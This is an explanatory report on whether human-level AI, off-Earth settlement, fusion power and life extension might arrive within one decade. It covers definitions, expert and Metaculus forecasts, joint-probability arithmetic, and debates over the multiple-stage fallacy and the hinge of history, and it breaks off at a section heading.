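# Could human-level AI, off-Earth settlement and other transformative milestones arrive in the same decade?

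## What counts as a milestone, a settlement and a cluster

Some forecasters expect several technologies, each able to change how most people live, to arrive within about ten years of one another. The usual candidates are AI that matches people at intellectual work, communities on the Moon or Mars, electricity from nuclear fusion, and medicine that adds decades to human life. Other forecasters think this very unlikely. The main reason to expect it is that AI able to do research could speed up work in every other field at once. The main reasons to doubt it are that many separate conditions would all have to be met, building and testing physical things takes years, and forecasts of this kind have failed before. An early example is a 1964 Delphi study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and see a summary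 of the group's answers between rounds.

The question matters because institutions adapt slowly. A legislature or drug regulator that faces one such change in a generation has time to make mistakes and correct them, but if it faces four in ten years, it has much less time for each. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, illustrates this by imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. On that schedule, less than four years separate the first nonstop flight across the Pacific from the first Moon landing with a crew, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People would still think and negotiate at their old speed, as if they were living through the real century awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. The paper also argues that AI will produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. The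 worry about institutions does not depend on that much stronger claim, because four milestones that arrived together by chance would leave just as little time to adapt.

A transformative milestone is a technological achievement expected to change how most people live or what humanity can do, together with a test that settles whether it has happened. The test is the part most often missing from forecasts. Phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "colonising space" have no agreed test, so two people who expect the same events can give dates decades apart.

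### Human-level AI

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people can. Forecasters use quite different tests for this, and the date they predict depends on the test.

The loosest common definition of human-level AI covers most knowledge work. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", where "most" leaves open which work counts and how to add it up. Early in 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, described a dispute over whether the model Claude Opus 4.5 already met that definition. She thought it did not, because it could not do tasks such as running a vending machine at a profit, but she also thought the term was too vague to be worth fighting over.

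The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter test, which requires a commercial AI system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The middle expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel surveyed will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050. A median date is either the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened, or the middle answer of a group.

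The experts' forecast assumes that the event will happen, and dropping that assumption makes the median date later. The conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Someone who gives the event only an 80% chance this century reaches even odds when the conditional forecast stands at 62.5% (50% divided by 80%). A straight line between the two dates puts that point somewhere around 2057. This is rough arithmetic on group medians, but it shows that the condition can shift the median date by several years.

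Superforecasters on the same panel gave a slightly earlier conditional median, 2047. Superforecasters are people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. For an earlier report on the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute required them to have either placed in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency or built a very accurate record on the public site Good Judgment Open.

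Tests that cover all work, including physical labour, can give a much later date. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One group estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The gap has exceeded sixty years in all three rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks and the two dates should therefore be close.

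Nobody knows why, but in the preprint of the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that respondents may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. Some may also have considered adoption, although the instructions were to consider only feasibility. The form of the question also affected the answers. Researchers who named a year for a given probability gave a 50% chance of reaching the all-tasks milestone within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who named a probability for a given year.

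The survey's dates are old for this field. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, and superforecasters even less. The gap between tasks and occupations is better evidence than either date, because it came from one survey whose respondents were drawn at random from the same pool. Forecasts on the website Metaculus show a similar but smaller gap. In October 2025 the crowd's estimate for "weakly general" AI was August 2027, while its estimate for the question in Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was October 2033.

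When different forecasters are compared, their views of AI can outweigh the difference in their tests. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses the name Top-Expert-Dominating AI for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than the Forecasting Research Institute's. Even so, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In the group's previous update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters explained that their dates assume the fastest progress that is technically feasible.

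The group also forecasts weaker systems, which readers can mistake for human-level AI. The Automated Coder would be good enough at coding that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher would be good enough that a company would prefer it to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues all expect this second system in 2027. Neither system would need to be any good at law, teaching or management.

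Cotra proposed the most demanding test, a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems, chips, power plants and robots that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died, including doing the mining, chip-making and construction. Cotra thought it possible within five years and more likely than not within ten, about eighty years ahead of the surveyed researchers' date for all occupations. The physical work matters for a cluster because AI that only thinks can design a reactor or a lunar habitat but needs people or machines to build it.

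### From a landing to a self-sustaining settlement

"Going to Mars" and "living on the Moon" can each refer to any of several steps.

| Step | Test | Moon | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed landing | A craft without people lands intact | Yes, since 1966 | Yes, since the 1970s |
| Crewed landing | People land on the surface | Yes, 1969–1972 | No |
| Permanent base | The site always has a crew, but depends on supplies and replacement crews from Earth | No | No |
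| Settlement | Members of a community live there indefinitely and raise families there | No | No |
| Self-sustaining settlement | The settlement would survive if supplies from Earth stopped | No | No |

The International Space Station has been continuously crewed since November 2000, so it meets the test for a permanent base in orbit. Nobody has yet established a permanent base on another world. Twelve people walked on the Moon under the Apollo programme, and the last of them left in 1972. Four astronauts flew around the Moon in 2026 without landing, and NASA plans the next crewed landing for 2028, according to *NASA adopting Apollo's urgency to build a moon base* (Associated Press report, carried by ABC News, 2026).

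The stages of NASA's current moon base project are easy to confuse. NASA's *Moon Base Architecture Users Guide* (2026) sets out three phases. The first delivers about 4,000 kilograms of payload to the surface and leads to a first crewed mission to the base; the second delivers about 60,000 kilograms and brings crews twice a year; the third delivers about 150,000 kilograms and ends in continuous crew presence. Scientific American gives dates of 2028 for a landing, 2032 for a crew every six months, and 2036 for a permanent outpost. *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts* (Dinner, 2026) reports a plan for a base for astronauts by 2032, but that base may stand empty for part of the year, unlike the permanent one planned for 2036.

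Neither date is for a settlement, though descriptions of the base can suggest one. Baird (2026), in *Moon Base*, NASA's own introduction to the project, describes a place where astronauts will "live, work, and explore". IBTimes UK's *NASA's $20B Moon Base Means Humans Could Live on the Lunar Surface* calls the same base a "settlement" whose first residents arrive after 2032. But the last phase, in NASA's words as quoted in Dezeen's *NASA says "living and working on the moon will become reality"*, consists of "routine crew rotations and continuous surface activity" in semi-permanent modules, so crews would return to Earth rather than stay permanently.

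Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, has made these steps even harder to tell apart. In February 2026 he wrote that SpaceX had shifted to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which it could "potentially" achieve in under ten years, while Mars would take more than twenty. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026) reproduces the post. Countryman's *SpaceX prioritising lunar city over Mars project* (2026) repeats those dates and adds two more: an uncrewed lunar landing in March 2027, and the start, though not the completion, of a Mars city within five to seven years. *Musk Embraces the Moon* instead describes those five to seven years as the wait before the first flights to Mars. Musk had earlier given 2026 for uncrewed flights there and 2028 for crewed ones. "Self-growing" is also vague, since a town could make its own building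 material from lunar soil and still import its medicines and computer chips.

A date for one step only limits how soon the next can happen, but the two dates are easily confused because each step is progress towards the next. A settlement always has people in it, so the chance of a settlement on the Moon by 2040 cannot be higher than the chance that people live there continuously by 2040, and it may be far lower. Apollo astronauts first landed on the Moon in 1969, and more than half a century later there is still no base. Frank Rubio, an astronaut on NASA's next mission, told the Associated Press that the long-term presence makes the present plan so much harder than Apollo's short visits.

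### Fusion power and much longer lives

Fusion power, the production of electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, arrives when a plant sells fusion electricity to customers and keeps selling it. A laboratory shot that releases more energy than the fuel absorbed does not count, nor does a contract for future delivery or a single burst of current to the grid. Sustained sale is a useful test because the plant must produce more power than it consumes, run reliably and find a buyer. The test does not require fusion to be cheap or common, so most households might notice nothing for years.

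Much longer lives count as a milestone once researchers show that a treatment adds decades to human life. The slow rise in average life expectancy from better medicine and sanitation does not count, nor does a drug that lengthens the lives of mice. The milestone may come later than the treatment's invention, because it could take years for enough treated people to outlive expectations and prove that the treatment works.

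The tests apply at different stages between invention and use. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, while the fusion test requires a product on the market and the longevity test requires results in people. Two inventions made in the same year could therefore qualify as milestones ten or twenty years apart.

### Three meanings of "the same decade"

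A cluster is two or more named milestones arriving within the same ten-year period. The names matter because the number of possible pairs grows quickly as milestones are added. Four milestones make six pairs, so "at least two of these four" is a far weaker claim than "all four", and weaker than "human-level AI and a settlement".

"The same decade" can mean three things. It can mean a *named decade*, such as the 2030s, which would exclude a pair of milestones in 2039 and 2041 even though they are only two years apart. It can mean *any decade*, that is, any ten-year period, so human-level AI in 2081 and fusion power in 2088 would qualify. Or it can mean *within ten years of human-level AI*, which counts only milestones reached in the ten years after that AI arrives. This is the natural reading for people who expect AI to cause the rest. It excludes a fusion plant that opens two years before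 the AI arrives, and also a settlement and a longevity treatment that arrive together thirty years after it.

The any-decade version is at least as probable as the named-decade version or the AI version, because an outcome that satisfies either of those also satisfies it. A forecaster can defend the any-decade version without claiming anything about the 2030s.

With the dates already given, the answer depends heavily on these choices. If human-level AI arrives at the end of 2027, which the AI Futures Project thinks quite possible, and NASA has its continuously crewed Moon base in 2036, the two events fall within ten years of each other, with the base following the AI. But they fall in different calendar decades, and the base is not a settlement. If human-level AI instead arrives in 2050, the expert panel's conditional median, the base comes fourteen years before it, too early for the two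 to form a cluster.

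## How to calculate the chance of several milestones in one decade

If two milestones have fixed dates, such as 2036 for a Moon base and 2050 for human-level AI, comparing the dates shows whether they form a cluster. Forecasters are rarely sure of a date, so they usually give each milestone a probability. The chance of a cluster is then a joint probability, the chance that several events all happen. The separate probabilities limit the joint probability but do not determine it.

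### Two milestones

Suppose one milestone has probability p of arriving in a given decade, and another has probability q. The probability that both arrive is at least p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of p and q.

The reason is easiest to see by picturing 100 equally likely futures. Every future with both milestones includes the less likely one, so the chance of both can't exceed the chance of the less likely one. The lower limit is above zero only when the two probabilities add up to more than 1. If 70 futures contain the first milestone and 60 contain the second, at least 30 must contain both, because 70 and 60 add up to 30 more than the 100 futures available.

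The relationship between the milestones determines where the joint probability falls between the limits. If they are independent, meaning that learning that one had happened would not change the chance of the other, the joint probability is p times q.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that human-level AI has a 0.5 chance of arriving within ten years and a permanent base on Mars has a 0.05 chance. These chances add up to less than 1, so the chance of both milestones could be as low as zero. It cannot be higher than 0.05, and if the milestones are independent it is 0.025.

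If AI would help to build the base, the calculation needs conditional probabilities, each the chance of one event given another. For example, the base might have a 0.08 chance if human-level AI arrives in the period and a 0.02 chance if it does not. The overall chance of a base is still 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.05, but the chance of both is now 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04. Of 100 futures, 50 have human-level AI, and four of those also have a base. One of the other 50 has a base, so four of the five futures with a base also have human-level AI.

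The chance of both milestones cannot exceed the chance of the less likely one. If the chance of AI rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and the chance of a base stayed at 0.05, the joint probability could not pass 0.05. A forecaster might instead become more confident about AI while keeping the chance of a base at 0.08 with AI and 0.02 without it. Raising the chance of AI to 0.9 then raises the chance of a base to 0.074 and the chance of both to 0.072. Even if AI were certain, the chance of both would be only 0.08. Two people who disagree about the chance of both should therefore spend most of their time on how likely the base is given AI, which depends on how much AI would speed up the building of rockets and habitats.

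That conditional probability also has to account for when AI arrives. The time left to use it falls from nine years if it arrives in the first year to one if it arrives in the ninth. The 0.08 is an average over early and late arrivals, so a forecaster who considers only early arrivals will set it too high.

### At least three out of five

With more milestones there are more ways to get a cluster. Take five, each with a 0.2 chance of arriving in the decade, and ask how likely it is that at least three arrive. If they are independent, the steps are:

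- Exactly three: there are 10 ways to choose which three arrive, and each way has probability 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.00512, which gives 0.0512.
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064.
- All five: 0.2⁵ = 0.00032.

The total is about 0.058, or roughly one chance in seventeen.

The result changes if the milestones share a common cause, which is one development, such as AI that does research, that changes the chance of several milestones at once. Suppose this development has a 0.5 chance of appearing. Each milestone has a 0.35 chance if it appears and a 0.05 chance if it does not, so each milestone's overall chance is still 0.2, the average of the two. The milestones are independent within each case, so the same calculation applies. It gives 0.235 with the common cause and 0.001 without it, which average to 0.118.

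| Milestones that arrive | All independent at 0.2 | Common cause present (0.35 each) | Common cause absent (0.05 each) | Average of the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 0.116 | 0.774 | 0.445 |
| One | 0.410 | 0.312 | 0.204 | 0.258 |
| Two | 0.205 | 0.336 | 0.021 | 0.179 |
| Three or more | 0.058 | 0.235 | 0.001 | 0.118 |

The common cause doubles the chance of a cluster of three without making any single milestone more likely. It also raises the chance that nothing arrives from 33% to 44%. The average number of arrivals is one in both versions, but the common cause bunches them into fewer decades. The chance that all five milestones arrive rises about eightfold, from 0.0003 to 0.0026.

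A forecaster who reads five separate forecasts of 20% therefore cannot tell whether the chance of three or more milestones is 6%, 12% or higher. Since the average number of arrivals is one, that chance can be at most one third. It would reach that limit only if milestones always came exactly three at a time or not at all.

### The next decade or some decade

A cluster in some decade of the coming century can be much more likely than a cluster in the next decade. If all five milestones are certain to arrive within the next hundred years, and each is equally likely to fall in any of the ten decades, independently of the others, the chance that three or more arrive in the next decade is 0.0086, or one in 117. This is the same sum as before, with 0.1 in place of 0.2.

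The same figure applies to each of the other nine decades. Two decades cannot both contain three of the five milestones, so the chance that some decade contains three or more is the sum of the ten chances, 0.086, or about one in twelve. If the ten-year period can start at any date, not only at the turn of a decade, the chance rises to about 0.21.

The same beliefs therefore imply that the milestones are very unlikely to all arrive in a named decade, but have about a one-in-five chance of all arriving within some ten-year period. Evidence for early dates narrows the gap between these two probabilities.

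### The argument from many required steps

The usual case against a cluster is that too many things would have to go right. Set out in full, it runs as follows.

1. A cluster needs several milestones, and each milestone needs several conditions.
2. A combination of events cannot be more probable than the least probable event in it.
3. People tend to overrate detailed stories about the future, especially when one event in the story causes the next.
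4. A forecaster should therefore break the story into steps, estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiply.
5. With many uncertain steps the product is small, so a cluster is improbable.

A combination of events cannot be more probable than any one of them, but people sometimes judge that it is. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test involving a fictitious woman called Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and social justice. Most people tested thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Even doctoral students in decision science made this error, which is now called the conjunction fallacy.

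Their test on forecasters is closer to the subject of this report. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the second group's average was more than three times the first's, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

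People often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, and a causal link between the events seems to produce much of this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. Some 58% chose the second. When the question instead paired one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, the error rate fell to 29%. They argue that people naturally consider how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this raises their estimate of the chance that both occur. A forecast in which AI arrives and then delivers fusion power, long lives and a Mars base has the same structure. It can be reasonable to think that fusion would surely follow if we had such AI, but the chance of getting both also depends on the chance of getting the AI.

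Estimating counts instead of percentages can reduce this error. On another version of the health question, 65% of students made the error when they estimated percentages. Only 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11% when they also first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer based a wider criticism on effects like this, arguing that many such biases disappear once people work with frequencies, as Collins describes in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. In the heart attack question, the error became less common but did not disappear, and Tversky and Kahneman found it much harder to remove in the Linda problem. They also warned that they had designed their problems to provoke the error, so their rates do not show how common it is in ordinary life. Still, counting imagined futures out of 100, as in the Mars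 example above, is an easy precaution.

These experiments give a reason to distrust the feeling that a cluster is likely, but they don't measure its probability, which the argument calculates by multiplication.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the best-known attempt to make a forecast of this kind by multiplying probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for a contest that defined transformative AI roughly as AI able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they took to mean $25 an hour. They listed ten conditions, estimated the chance of each given the ones before it, and multiplied the estimates.

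| Condition, by 2043 | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms exist | 60% |
| The AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
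| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

None of the ten figures looks absurd alone, and seven are 60% or more. If the result were right, any cluster of milestones that includes AI of this kind would have at most a 0.4% chance of happening before 2043, however good the prospects for fusion or Mars.

The paper gives transformative AI a much higher chance of arriving by 2100, at 41%. In later comments, Sanders roughly guessed 3% by 2053 and agreed that AI short of the transformative standard was far more likely by 2043. He compared progress to an S-shaped curve and thought the steep part might not begin within twenty years. Views of AI have also changed considerably since 2023. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, forecasters became sceptical of early dates during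 2025, but in early 2026 many experts began to predict an imminent surge.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The standard reply is that the method can make almost anything look improbable. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates this with a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put the chance at 74%.

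Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, blamed three mistakes for making estimates too low when forecasters multiply the chances of several stages. Forecasters use the chance they would give a stage today, when they should use its chance if every earlier stage had succeeded. Even those who know this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than experiencing one. Forecasters also overlook other routes to the same outcome, so they count optional stages as required. Finally, people avoid extreme probabilities, and multiplying enough middling ones gives a result near zero. Ten stages at 70% each multiply to about 3%, while ten at 95% multiply to about 60%.

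The AI Alignment Forum's reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy* is more cautious and calls the fallacy "purported". By its account, Silver's low initial figure may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people, but Silver was wrong to think that Trump would have only a 50% chance at each of the last two stages if he had already passed the first four.

Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) an egregious case, but Kaufman defended the method. He replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one route far likelier than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. The person who reposted the exchange pointed to a difficulty in Kaufman's estimate, which had about thirty steps. The early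 steps, getting a body frozen and keeping it frozen, had about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, something surprising must have happened. Perhaps cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds of nearly every later step, and few people can adjust thirty estimates for a change like that.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, but said they had guarded against the known errors. They agreed with a reader's objection that low running costs and mass production of chips tend to go together, but said their 46% estimate for chips and power already reflected this and would otherwise have been much lower.

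It is hard to be confident that the paper adjusted enough for how the steps depend on each other. If all five technical conditions have been met by 2043, no war or depression has stopped them, so most of the chance of derailment should already be gone. Yet the paper's five probabilities of avoiding derailment multiply to 38%, which cuts the final estimate by more than half. Progress on one step can also make up for a shortfall in another, since more efficient software needs fewer chips. A commenter on the paper compared this to adding five random quantities. The sum has an even chance of being above average, but requiring each quantity to be above average would lower the estimate to one in 32.

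The result is also very sensitive to such adjustments. Moving each of the ten figures halfway to 100%, so that 60% becomes 80% and 16% becomes 58%, raises the product thirtyfold, from 0.4% to about 12%.

The chance of A, B and C all happening always equals the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given both, so multiplication itself is not a fallacy. The sceptics are right to multiply when every step is required and each later figure assumes the earlier steps have happened. If a step is optional, or a later figure describes the world as it is today, their critics are right to object.

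A forecast that names human-level AI, fusion power and a Mars base requires all three, which lowers its chance. Each milestone may have several routes, which raises it, since several rocket designs could supply a base and several kinds of reactor could sell electricity. A forecast of "at least three of five" can come true through any of ten trios, so the chance of one particular trio badly understates it. If AI is a common cause of the other milestones, the chance of each milestone, given that another has arrived, should be well above today's estimate. In the Mars example, a forecaster who learned that the base existed should raise the chance of human-level AI from 0.5 to 0.8.

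People who expect a cluster of milestones can make the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a long list of alternative routes can make an event look too likely. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works, but if the true chance of each is 3%, the total is only 26%. Similarly, someone who keeps adding technologies to the list of possible milestones will find a cluster in almost any decade.

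### Are exceptional times too rare to expect?

Most decades are not exceptional, so a forecast that the coming one will be deserves suspicion even before we examine its steps. The most careful version of this argument addresses a larger claim than several milestones arriving in one decade. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, MacAskill (2020) took this to mean that people alive now are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. He defined influence as how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time.

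The philosopher MacAskill starts from the rule that people should reason as if they were drawn at random from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as probable if someone is in that group as if they are not. For a well-run medical trial with a conventionally significant result, the equivalent factor is about three. Arguments about the importance of AI are informal, and MacAskill does not see how they could provide a factor of ten million.

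MacAskill adds that the claim is "fishy", which is worse than being improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is very improbable, but a person who sees a random-looking order has no reason to doubt their eyes. If the cards come out in perfect order, they should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. Similarly, a person whose reasoning leads to "my own time is the most important ever" should first suspect the reasoning. Events seem more important when they are close to us, and people have made this mistake before. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si was partly right, since Qin did go on to unify China.

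The philosopher Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replied that the tiny starting probability comes from assuming that the future will be huge. Parfit thought the present decisive partly because humanity might not survive it. If the number of future people, N, is uncertain, the starting probability should be the average of 1/N, not 1 divided by the average of N. For example, if N is equally likely to be ten or a million, the average of 1/N is about 0.05, while 1 divided by the average is 0.000002. Mogensen calculated that a 10% chance that the present generation is the last makes the starting probability at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure for a future of a trillion trillion people. The result is roughly one in 77,000, which is still small, but evidence could overcome it.

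MacAskill concedes that the present is unusual. Humanity lives on one planet, and if it spreads to the stars, almost everyone who ever lives will live after it does. The world economy has been growing by about 3.5% a year, which cannot last. Even at 2% a year, output after 10,000 years would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth also means that people work through possible inventions quickly, so they are more likely to reach the important ones. He thinks this is evidence that the most influential period may come within the next few thousand years, but not that it is now.

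In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), Holden Karnofsky admits that the strangeness of his view kept him sceptical for years, then compares it with two alternatives. A cautious person might think that humanity will settle the galaxy but will need 100,000 years to develop the means. On a chart of the galaxy's history, that delay is less than one pixel wide, so the cautious person also places the present at the very start of a unique transition. A sceptic might think that humanity will never settle the galaxy, but being nearly certain of that requires great confidence about the limits of technology, human choices or extinction. Karnofsky concludes that every view makes the present extraordinary, so strangeness is no objection to his own.

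This argument answers anyone who rejects a cluster merely because it would be remarkable, but it does little to support a particular date. A delay of 100,000 years would be consistent with Karnofsky's picture but would rule out a cluster in the 2030s. MacAskill's distinction between "some century soon" and "now" matters even more for a single decade.

Saying that a decade will contain a cluster of milestones is also a much weaker claim than saying that it is the hinge of history. Only one period can be the most influential ever, but several decades could each contain a cluster of different milestones, so the starting probability need not be anywhere near one in a hundred million. It depends on which decades are included in the comparison. Our species is about 300,000 years old, or 30,000 decades. If one of those held a cluster, a forecaster would need evidence favouring the claim by a factor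 of about 30,000 to reach even odds for the next decade. Fewer than 23 decades have passed since 1800, and if one in 23 held a cluster, the evidence would only need to favour the claim by a factor of 22. The shorter span is the fairer comparison because no decade before industry and organised research could have produced a fusion plant or a Moon base.

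## What expert panels and forecasting platforms expect

Most predicted dates for human-level AI come from surveys of AI researchers, panels that mix experts with practised forecasters, and websites such as Metaculus that combine the predictions of anyone who signs up. The dates range from 2027 to 2116, partly because these groups use different tests for human-level AI and partly because different people answer. Most of the groups have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

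### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started this panel in June 2025 and sends it new questions roughly every month. The panel has more than 300 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy research, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters come from its eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The dates assume that AI passes the panel's test before 2100, and both groups gave that an 80% chance.

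The experts' forecast is spread widely around 2050. They give human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The forecast therefore gives about a 20% chance to each of five outcomes: human-level AI arrives by 2039, between 2040 and 2050, between 2051 and 2065, between 2066 and 2099, or not before 2100. These figures combine medians from separate questions, so they may not match any one expert's view.

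On these figures, the chance that human-level AI and a Moon settlement both arrive between 2040 and 2050 is at most 20%.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree that human-level AI exists, so the last 20% includes the possibility that it arrives this century without most of the panel agreeing that it has. An expert who expects the technology but also expects the panel to argue about it should give a lower figure than one who expects a quick consensus.

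*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in the panel's first rounds, about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Adding more experts would make the median more precise but would do little to reduce the disagreement or the uncertainty.

Participants in the eighth round also forecast how much AI will matter by 2040, using a scale that Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10.

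The experts gave a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but only about a 20% chance that it will pass the test for human-level AI by 2039. Part of the difference may arise because a few very high answers can pull up an average but not a median. Some panelists may also think that AI could transform society before it can do every office job. If they are right, AI could bring other milestones forward before it counts as human-level.

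The panel is coming to expect larger effects. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered this question in both the first and eighth rounds, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

The largest series of forecasts by AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It surveys people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 352 answered in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest round, from 2024. The dates of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations come from the 2023 round. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the date for all tasks had been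 2060 a year earlier. It also warns that researchers optimistic about AI may be overrepresented in such surveys.

| Who answered | When | Test for AI | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | October 2025 | "Weakly general" AI | 2027 |
| People who took an online survey on AI progress | 2025 | Better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus users | October 2025 | General AI, including some robotics | 2033 |
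| AI researchers | 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Panel superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Panel experts | Spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |

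The AI researchers' two dates are 69 years apart, and the Metaculus users' two are six years apart. Similar people gave both dates in each pair, so the gaps come from the choice of test. The harder Metaculus test does require more of the AI, which must also be able to control a robot that assembles a model car from written instructions.

The panel's experts say 2050, while the people who took the online survey gave a median of 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that median and calls the respondents' dates "fairly aggressive". Definitions cannot explain the gap, because the survey required the AI to beat humans at every cognitive task, which is at least as hard as the panel's test, and a harder test should give a later date. The panel also assumed that the AI arrives this century, and dropping that assumption would widen the gap. The two groups disagree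 about how fast AI will improve, perhaps because people who choose to take a survey on AI progress already expect a lot of it.

The AI researchers' date of 2047 is also surprisingly early, because it comes before the panel's even though the researchers' test was harder. It included physical tasks and required machines to be cheaper than people, whereas the panel's test leaves out physical tasks and lets the AI cost up to five times as much as human labour. The researchers also answered more than two years before the panel, when AI was much weaker.

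Even specialists mix up these tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the 69-year gap as one between full automation of labour and AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That phrase comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. AI Impacts used an all-tasks test, which is much harder to meet. The panel's own announcement also uses two tests. Its main text compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote compares it with top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical tasks.

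### How the 2022 tournament turned out

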